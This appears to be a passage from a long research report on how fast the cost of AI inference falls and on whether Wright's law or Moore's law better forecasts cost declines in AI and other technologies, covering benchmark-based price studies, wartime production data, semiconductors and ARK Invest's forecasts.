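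The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months, even though each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

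### The price of a fixed benchmark score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The smallest has 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

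For each benchmark they fitted

$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} + \beta_2 t$$

where $Y$ is the score as a fraction and $t$ the time in years. The cost of a fixed score then falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a customer who cared only about those two things would not buy it.

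| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | All models | Best-value open-weight models | The same, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 1.6 | no estimate | no estimate |

The last two columns isolate the contribution of better methods. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so hosts should compete its price down to somewhere near cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the open-weight trend as mostly technical and attribute any faster fall among all models to competition. They then divide by the yearly improvement in hardware, which leaves about a threefold gain. On GPQA Diamond the full breakdown is

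$$5.3 \approx 3.2 \text{ (methods)} \times 1.43 \text{ (hardware)} \times 1.15 \text{ (competition)}$$

The competition factor is very uncertain, since it is about 2.5 on the mathematics benchmark instead of 1.15. The choice of hardware factor affects the breakdown less. Gundlach and colleagues used a 30% yearly fall in hardware cost, but the Epoch AI analysis they cite reports a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of only 1.30. Using 1.30 would put the gain from methods at about 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 would put it at about 3.1-fold.

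The choice of models is a bigger worry. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed or other skills. This is plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes the best offers on the market, not the typical model. As in the training estimates, "methods" includes better data.

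Earlier estimates were much higher. Epoch AI had found price falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on science questions. Those figures were based on prices per token, so they left out the effect of the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. They also covered far fewer models and came from the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI has since called them less than ideal evidence and now puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

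The rate depends on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. For easy tasks, the price has fallen little faster than it would have from better chips alone.

### Record performance has become more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model had the highest score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because a new record usually takes a larger model or longer reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the record costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

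Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved by 1.30 units a year on the scale $\ln(Y/(1-Y))$, but by only 0.68 at a fixed cost, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller in mathematics (2.6 units against 2.2) and software (1.10 against 0.89). Gundlach and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference, may have helped more on those two benchmarks. The trend in the cost of setting a record is rough, since only five to seven models did so on each benchmark.

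### Why the price of existing models barely moves

Wider data on what customers buy come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. Customers' use grew from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion, doubling about every ten weeks. This growth rate matters for using tokens as the measure of experience in Wright's law. Much of the growth could have come from OpenRouter winning customers from other sellers, but the number of tokens Google processes across its products grew at least as fast.

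Zhang and colleagues built several price indexes from the same data:

| Index | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −71% |
| Continuing versions, each counted equally | −14% |
| Continuing versions, weighted by tokens sold | about +11% |
| Average price paid per token | −17% |

The quality-adjusted index comes from a regression of the kind that statisticians use for computers and cars:

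$$\ln p_{it} = a_t + b \ln K_i + c \cdot x_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the list price of version $i$ in week $t$, $K_i$ is its capability, and $x_{it}$ covers its speed, how much text it can take in, whether it reasons and whether its weights are open. $a_t$ captures how the price of an unchanged set of features moves from week to week, and the index is $e^{a_t}$. A fall of 71% a year means the price drops by a factor of 3.4 each year, or halves in under seven months.

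The index for continuing versions instead tracks individual products. It averages the price changes of all versions on sale in two consecutive weeks, then links these weekly averages into a chain. If a model costs $10 per million tokens all year and a rival with the same features enters at $3, this index stays flat because neither product changed its price, while the quality-adjusted index falls as customers move to the rival.

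The large gap between the two indexes means that nearly all of the decline came from new models. Developers changed list prices in only 3.5% of the weekly observations. The weighted index even rose, because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their low introductory prices. The average price paid fell much less than the quality-adjusted price, so customers evidently used most of the gain to get better models instead of cheaper tokens.

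These figures use prices per token, and a flag for reasoning models is only a crude correction if newer models write more tokens for the same job. The data also come from OpenRouter, whose customers can switch models easily, and exclude large companies with negotiated discounts. Still, the factor of 3.4 is close to the 3.8 that Gundlach and colleagues found for all models on GPQA Diamond, which is reassuring because the two studies measure price differently.

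### Prices by tier, and Moore's law

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds much slower falls and concludes that prices beat Moore's law only for cheaper models. Du fitted exponential curves to 60 list prices from 2020 to 2026, divided into three tiers:

| Tier | Prices in sample | Half-life | Fall per year | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (under $0.50 per million input tokens) | 23 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 0.19 |
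| Mid ($0.50 to $5) | 25 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 0.31 |
| Flagship (over $5) | 12 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 0.03 |

The main reason for the difference is that Du does not adjust for quality. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does better on most benchmarks, cost $0.10 in February 2025. This is a 300-fold fall in under two years, or about 20-fold a year, but the two models are in different tiers and so no tier's curve includes it. Defining tiers by price also tends to hide declines, because a model that becomes cheap enough leaves its tier. (Du doesn't seem to apply the limits strictly, since the mid-tier series starts at about $60.)

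The comparison with Moore's law is also weaker than Du suggests. Moore's law, taken as a two-year half-life, corresponds to a decay rate of 0.35 a year. Du estimates rates of 0.63 for the economy tier and 0.45 for the mid tier, and the sample sizes and $R^2$ values imply standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.14. Both estimates are therefore within about one standard error of Moore's law. Du's test with resampled data shows only that prices fell. The study does reflect how developers price flagships, charging as much as customers will pay for the newest capabilities, but it provides little evidence about how fast any given capability gets cheaper.

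### Prices in late 2026

Prices in the cheapest tier fell very fast in the second half of 2026. Willison lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens in June and $0.20 at the end of July. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10, as do Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember. The previous Haiku cost $1. In the top tier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November at $8, 20% less than the models they replaced and 80 times the price of the cheapest tier. Google, however, scheduled its two leading Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December.

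Models with similar list prices can differ widely in cost per task. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same basic price, and both score about 34 on Artificial Analysis's index, Ember at its second-highest reasoning setting and Haiku at a high one. But a task costs about $0.12 with Ember and $0.25 with Haiku. In October, running the whole index cost $2,407 with Gemini 4 Argon, $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1, although all three scored 53. One unusual model can therefore distort an estimated trend, as it can with training computation.

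OpenAI's own comparison suggests that the price of a fixed capability was still falling quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and did a task for about 6 cents that had cost a dollar with those models. That is about a 17-fold fall in a year, above the usual range, but the figures come from a company advertising a price cut.

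Businesses are also paying less per token. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which uses spending data from the company's US business customers, reports that the effective price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this to both price cuts and customers switching to simpler models, so the 41% is not a measure of technical progress. The leading models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

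### The densing law

A model with half the parameters needs roughly half the arithmetic and half the memory traffic per token, so shrinking models is one of the main ways to make inference cheaper. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with "capability density":

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

A model's density is $\hat{N}(S)/N$, where $N$ is its number of parameters, $S$ is its benchmark score, and $\hat{N}(S)$ is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

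To estimate $\hat{N}$, the team trained six reference models with 5 million to 830 million parameters and fitted a scaling law for the loss. These models were too small to score much above chance on the benchmarks, so the team used larger public models to link loss to scores. The team then tracked the highest density among open models over time. That density doubled every 3.5 months in the version published in November 2025, which covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. This is about 11-fold growth a year.

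The densing law concerns model size, not price, but Xiao and colleagues also report that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 266-fold between the end of 2022 and August 2024. Under the law, density would have grown only about 50-fold in that time, so the remaining factor of roughly five must have come from hardware, better use of chips or lower margins.

Density doesn't measure training efficiency either, because a developer can raise a small model's density by training it on many more tokens than the reference model's trillion. This makes inference cheaper but training more expensive. The trend also follows the best model at each date on five popular benchmarks, so models trained with those benchmarks in mind probably have an advantage.

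### Where the savings come from, and which of them have limits

**Batching** spreads the cost of reading a model from memory. To write one token, a chip has to load every parameter that the model uses, and with a single customer it spends nearly all its time doing this. If it writes the next token for $S$ customers at once, it can load the parameters once for all of them. With $N$ parameters of $b$ bytes each, a chip that does $P$ operations and moves $W$ bytes per second needs at least

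$$t \geq \max\left(\frac{2NS}{P}, \frac{Nb}{W}\right)$$

Adding customers costs almost nothing until the two terms are equal, at $S = bP/2W$. For an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit parameters, this is about 300 customers, after which the cost per token stops falling. The practical limit is lower because the chip also has to store and read the data it has saved about each customer's text.

**Lower precision** reduces $b$. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their memory traffic fourfold, but just two more halvings would reach the limit of one bit.

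**Speculative decoding** gets several tokens from one reading of the parameters. OpenAI describes running a small draft model alongside the main one. The draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If it accepts each guess with probability $a$ and the draft model makes $k$ guesses, a pass yields on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

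tokens. With $a = 0.8$ and four guesses this is 3.4, and no number of guesses can take it past 5. The benefit also shrinks with large batches, because checking guesses uses arithmetic that the chip could spend on other customers.

There is also a limit to how far competition can lower prices. Zhang and colleagues put the median gross margin at 73%, so running the model costs 27% of the price. At that margin, providers could cut the price 3.7-fold without any technical progress before reaching the running cost.

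Smaller models have more room to improve, since each new generation of large models can write better training material for the next small ones. But Xiao and colleagues found that models made by pruning or distilling a larger one usually had lower density than the original, so they lost more capability than their size alone would predict. Epoch AI expects that models below some size can't be good general agents, no matter how developers train them. It also warns that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, which would exaggerate the measured fall in price.

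Factual knowledge per parameter already seems to have reached such a limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on how many facts they knew. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed number of parameters should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was about a tenth of that and indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but a model that needs to know many obscure facts still has to be large or use extra tokens to look them up.

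## How well does Wright's law forecast costs in other technologies?

Wright's law forecasts the costs of technologies that are improving fairly well, but hardly better than Moore's law. In most industries cumulative production has grown at a steady rate, so the two laws predict nearly the same costs. They differ on whether producing more of something makes it cheaper. The best evidence on that question comes from the Second World War, and it suggests that experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

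### What Wright measured in 1936

Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, compared the labour cost of aircraft with the number built. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, his hypothesis concerned the cumulative average, which is all the labour so far divided by all the aircraft so far. People now usually apply the law to the cost of the latest unit, but this hardly affects the learning rate. If the average is $aX^b$, the total is $aX^{1+b}$, and the next aircraft takes about

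$$\frac{d}{dX}\left(aX^{1+b}\right) = (1+b)\,aX^b$$

With Wright's exponent of −0.32, the next aircraft takes about 68% as much labour as the average aircraft built so far, and both amounts of labour fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright attributed the fall in cost to workers' growing experience with the process and the materials, and to better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only the manufacture of a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Later researchers have applied the law to whole industries whose products changed from year to year.

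Lafond and colleagues think 20% long seemed to be the normal learning rate almost certainly because of which products people happened to have studied. Across their own 51 technologies, the median rate is about 34%, with a range from 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars. The second-highest rate, 83% for milk, is hard to take seriously. Milk production grew so slowly that cumulative production would take about a century to double, yet the formula attributes all of the industry's 2% annual improvement in performance to that growth.

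### Why the two laws usually agree

In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that Wright's law follows from Moore's law if cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose cost and cumulative production follow

$$C = C_0 e^{-mt} \qquad X = X_0 e^{rt}$$

The second equation gives $t = \ln(X/X_0)/r$. Putting this into the first gives

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-m/r}$$

which is Wright's law with $b = -m/r$. The argument also works in reverse, so anyone who sees only the two steady trends can't tell which law produced them. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate $m = 0.121$ and $r = 0.318$, which implies an exponent of −0.381. The exponent they get by fitting Wright's law directly is −0.380.

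Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 units, the current cost is $100, the learning rate is 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. While that growth continues, cost falls by 10.6% a year under either law. From year 6 on, however, annual production stays at about 2,340 units.

| Year | Cumulative production | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
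|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 8,000 | $51 | $51 |
| 8 | 12,700 | $41 | $44 |
| 12 | 22,100 | $26 | $37 |
| 16 | 31,400 | $17 | $33 |

Two years after growth stops, the two laws' forecasts differ by only 8%, and the costs of many products vary by that much from one year to the next for no obvious reason. Telling which law forecasts better takes a long slowdown, and few datasets contain one.

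Cumulative production also hides most of the ups and downs in annual production. If an industry has made 10,000 units and its output drops from 1,000 a year to 500, its experience still grows by 5% that year instead of 10%. Lafond and colleagues derive a general formula. If annual production grows at an average rate $g$ with random yearly variation $\sigma$, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about

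$$\sigma \sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}$$

With $g$ and $\sigma$ both at 10%, this is 2.2%. A recession that looks dramatic in production figures may therefore provide very little evidence about which law is right.

### Forecasting tests

Researchers test the two laws by hindcasting. They pick a past year, fit each law to the data up to that year, forecast later costs and compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

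Nagy and colleagues compared how well six laws forecast costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on annual production (economies of scale), and two laws that each combined two causes. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did somewhat worse at long horizons, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The law based on annual production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that past production matters as well as a factory's current scale.

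Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other sources of progress.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and about a factor of five for 2030.

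Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually bad year raises every later cost. If a forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error is

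$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the true trend. With five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 20, so uncertainty about the trend contributes twice as much as future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, most of them from the same database that Nagy and colleagues used. Each forecast used only six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by allowing a good or bad year to make another like it more likely. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable.

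Lafond and colleagues then applied the same method to both laws, using 51 of these technologies. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, most clearly at the longest horizons, but Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the long-horizon result because it rested on so few forecasts.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how small the difference is. The table uses their approximate error formula for a forecast ten years ahead and assumes that cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate.

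| | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, as a share of the starting price | 30% | 30% |
| 95% range | 9% to 97% | 8% to 106% |

The laws' central forecasts are nearly identical, and the uncertainty around them is far larger than any difference between the laws. Even with 41 years of data on a technology known for getting cheaper, the forecast range includes both a tenfold fall in price and almost no fall.

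### The advantage of knowing future production

These tests favored Wright's law because its forecasts used the true cumulative production for each later year, which a real forecaster would have to predict. At a learning rate of 20%, overestimating future cumulative production by a factor of two makes the cost forecast 20% too low.

The true production figures may also contain information about the costs being forecast. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so unexpectedly high production in a later year is partly a sign that the price had fallen. The Wright's law forecasts therefore used information that no forecaster has in advance, yet they were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate for forecasts in which nothing unusual happens to production. Wright's law is more useful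 to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology, if increasing production really does lower cost.

Some comparisons have been less close. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior to Moore's law. They also cite a 2016 study by Christopher Magee and others that favors Moore's law, because it found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience (measured by the number of patents each year) did not grow exponentially.

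The tests also mostly cover technologies that were improving. The data come largely from published experience curves, and researchers have less reason to publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This made sense for their purpose, but a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't know whether it will improve.

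The cost trend broke in coal power. In their history of coal-fired electricity in the United States, McNerney and colleagues found that the cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls caused at least part of the rise. The share of coal's energy that plants turned into electricity climbed from under 3% in the 1880s to over 30% by around 1960, then stopped improving. The price of coal fluctuated for more than a century without a long-term trend. The industry kept gaining experience throughout, so a forecaster using either law in 1970 would have badly underestimated later construction costs. Even if construction became much cheaper, the electricity would still cost at least as much as the coal used to generate it.

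### Does more production cause lower costs?

Models of climate policy often use Wright's law to predict how much cheaper a clean technology will become if governments pay for more of it. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns of serious problems with this approach. Costs can fall for reasons unrelated to an industry's own experience, such as better materials from other industries, and lower costs lead customers to buy more. Both effects link falling costs to rising cumulative production, even if nobody learns anything from production.

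Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model in two equations. In the first, cost depends on both experience and time:

$$C = C_0 X^{b} e^{-ht}$$

Here $b$ is the true effect of experience and $h$ is the rate of outside progress. In the second, the quantity $Q$ that customers buy each year depends on cost and on a separate growth in demand at rate $d$:

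$$Q = D_0 C^{-\varepsilon} e^{dt}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when cost falls by 1%. If everything grows steadily, annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate. A researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will then find the exponent

$$\hat{b} = \frac{bd - h}{\varepsilon h + d}$$

Suppose production has no effect on cost, so $b = 0$. Outside progress lowers cost by 3% a year, demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and the elasticity is 1. Then $\hat{b} = -0.03/0.08 = -0.375$, which is a learning rate of 23%. The researcher would find a perfect experience curve with a slope close to Wright's, even though a government that paid for extra production would not reduce the cost.

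A regression that includes both time and experience has trouble separating their effects if experience grows steadily. The logarithm of experience is then nearly a straight line in time, so many different ways of dividing the cost decline between the two fit the data almost equally well. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend could change the estimated effect of experience by more than a factor of ten. More data of the same kind would improve the estimates only slowly, so researchers need a case where production rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost.

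### Evidence from the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production between 1940 and 1945. The armed forces bought what the war required, and in 1943 a War Department board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production rose rapidly, levelled off and then fell, so it did not follow a steady exponential trend. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, entered production in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car still kept falling, as Wright's law predicts while an industry continues to gain experience.

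The researchers assembled three datasets, including cost records that one researcher found in the US National Archives. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the average monthly fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a time trend common to all products.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
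|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

For the labour data, a standard regression on experience alone gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's. The 14% in the table comes from a regression on month-to-month changes that includes the time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress both mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

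This is good evidence that production can lower costs, but the even split is a rough average. Experience and time were still fairly closely correlated, at 59% to 86%, compared with over 90% in a well-known study of the chemical industry. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, but the estimate is then so uncertain that the original could still be right. The results also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Under the assumptions they considered plausible, the time trend's share could be as high as about 70%.

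The labour figures probably overstate learning for another reason. A factory that buys more machinery needs fewer hours of work per aircraft even if nobody has learned anything. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships found that new equipment explained much of the gain economists had credited to experience. The two datasets that measure full cost avoid this problem, and experience accounts for the smaller share in both.

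The result may not fully apply to other technologies, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, as in Wright's study, while most technologies with long experience curves have gone through many designs. The researchers also had no monthly figures for research spending, so they could not separate its effect from those of experience and time.

### Why would costs follow a power law?

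Even if experience lowers costs, it isn't obvious why each doubling of cumulative production should reduce them by the same percentage. In 1986 John Muth proposed that this pattern, a power law, arises when people search at random for cheaper methods. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues explain and extend his argument in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

Suppose each attempt yields a method whose cost is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the manufacturer keeps the cheapest method so far. If the current cost is $c$, the chance that the next attempt beats it is also $c$. A successful attempt halves the cost on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

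$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -\frac{c}{2} \times c = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

where $t$ counts attempts. The solution falls in proportion to $1/t$. The exact average is $1/(1+t)$, so it takes 9 attempts to bring the cost to 0.1 and 99 to bring it to 0.01. Each success cuts the cost by a similar proportion, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, and the combination produces a power law.

On its own, this gives a learning rate of 50% per doubling of attempts, much higher than in most industries. But very cheap methods may be scarcer than in this example. If the chance of finding a method cheaper than $c$ is proportional to $c^\gamma$, the cost after $t$ attempts falls as $t^{-1/\gamma}$, so progress is slower when $\gamma$ is larger.

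McNerney and colleagues added the fact that parts of a technology affect one another. A new engine may require a different gearbox, for instance. In their model a technology has $n$ components, and changing any one of them also changes the costs of $d - 1$ others. An attempt goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random and find the components that depend on it.
2. Draw new random costs for the whole group.
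3. Keep the changes if the group's total cost falls, and otherwise discard them.

All $d$ costs have to come out well together, so the chance of success is proportional to $c^{\gamma d}$ instead of $c^\gamma$. This gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \propto -c^{\,\gamma d + 1} \qquad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

If $\gamma d = 3$, cost falls by 21% with each doubling of attempts, close to Wright's figure, and if $\gamma d = 6$, it falls by 11%. The number of components affects how long cost takes to reach its eventual rate of decline, but not the rate itself. A large technology made of fairly independent parts can therefore improve faster than a small one whose parts all depend on each other.

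In real designs some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve gradually comes to dominate the total cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is one bottleneck, cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone improves it. Fluctuations average out when there are many bottlenecks, so progress looks smooth.

The model is a simplification, because engineers don't choose designs at random and can change how the parts connect. It is also hard to test, since nobody can measure $\gamma$ directly. But it offers a plausible explanation for why power laws appear in industries that otherwise have little in common.

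In the model, cost falls with the number of attempts at improvement, $t$, whether or not production drives those attempts. If a manufacturer tries something new with every unit it makes, the result is Wright's law. If the number of attempts grows exponentially for some other reason, such as rising research budgets, cost falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's law. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative production, investment, research spending and time as possible stand-ins for attempts, but note that researchers disagree about which is best. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that, at a large chemical company, cost followed production experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. They argued that firms do more research on products they expect to make in large quantities, which would make experience a sign of research effort as well as a source of learning.

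### Semiconductors

Moore stated his law for semiconductors, but Wright's law fits them equally well. Lafond and colleagues fitted both laws to nearly four decades of data on transistors and on DRAM, the standard working memory in computers.

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per year | 39% | 36% |
| Growth in cumulative production per year | 79% | 89% |
| Exponent that Sahal's formula implies | −0.86 | −0.70 |
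| Exponent from fitting Wright's law | −0.85 | −0.68 |
| Learning rate | 44% | 38% |
| Unexplained yearly variation, Moore's law | 0.240 | 0.383 |
| Unexplained yearly variation, Wright's law | 0.226 | 0.380 |

Wright's law leaves 6% less variation unexplained than Moore's law for transistors and 1% less for DRAM. Moore's law fits better for hard disks, another technology with very rapid progress (0.314 against 0.364 for Wright's law, where lower is better). Chip production grew too steadily for these results to show which law is right.

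Data on individual chips are more informative. In a 1994 study of seven generations of DRAM, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow used quarterly figures for each manufacturer and found an average learning rate of about 20% within a generation, roughly half the 38% for DRAM as a whole. At 20% per doubling, growth of 89% a year in cumulative production would lower costs by only about 18% a year, compared with the actual 36%. The comparison is loose, since a manufacturer's experience with a new generation starts from zero and at first doubles very quickly. But the amount of memory on a chip is fixed within a generation, so much of the long-run fall in costs probably came from moving to new generations with more memory per chip.

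According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Irwin and Klenow also found strong spillovers of experience between firms in different countries, but experience with one generation of chips helped with another in only two of the seven cases. Applying Wright's law to DRAM as a whole assumes that every chip ever made still helps lower the cost of the next one. If most of what manufacturers learned was useful only for the generation they were making, something else that grew alongside production must explain much of the smooth long-run curve, most likely research on new designs and manufacturing equipment.

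## Does Wright's law describe efficiency gains in AI?

Wright's law can be made to fit the falling cost of AI, but the fit is poor evidence that production causes the fall. The estimated learning rate ranges from about 20% to over 60%, depending on what counts as experience, and Moore's law fits the same prices equally well. The best-known forecasts that cite Wright's law come from an investment firm, and their record so far is mixed.

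### ARK Invest's claim

Fortune (2023) reported that ARK Invest, the firm Cathie Wood founded and runs, relies on Wright's law in much of its yearly *Big Ideas* research to predict when a technology will reach the mass market. ARK's Brett Winton has argued on the firm's podcast that Wright's law is a better forecasting tool than Moore's. ARK sells funds that invest in AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in fast progress.

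Wood restated the claim on a conference panel in May 2026 (Milken Institute, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, 2026). She said that the combined cost of AI hardware and software falls 54% with each cumulative doubling, and that training costs are falling 75% and inference costs up to 95%, presumably per year. At 54% per doubling, costs fall 75% a year if experience grows 3.4-fold a year, but a 95% fall requires 14-fold growth. Wood described the experience variable only as "a metric of data per unit of a computing power", which is too vague for anyone else to reproduce the figure.

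ARK has given quite different rates over the years:

| Year | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Training an image classifier | 90% | not given |
| 2022 | AI chips, per unit of performance | 48% | 37.5% |
| 2023 | Training a model as good as GPT-3 | 70% | not given |
| 2026 | Training | 75% | 54% (hardware and software) |

ETF Trends quotes another ARK estimate, that training costs halve every nine months, or fall by 60% a year. The rates don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different products and periods. But a yearly rate with no production figure is a form of Moore's law, regardless of what ARK calls it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, explicitly describes the same kind of trend as a function of time. In a February 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold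 every 12 months.

### How ARK's forecasts have turned out

The clearest test is a forecast ARK Invest made in May 2020. ARK's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) put the cost of training ResNet-50, an image classifier, at about $1,000 in 2017 and $10 in 2019, and ARK forecast a cost of $1 by the end of 2020. The lowest cost in 2020 was $7.43, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives $5 for 2021, which is still five times what ARK had forecast for the end of 2020.

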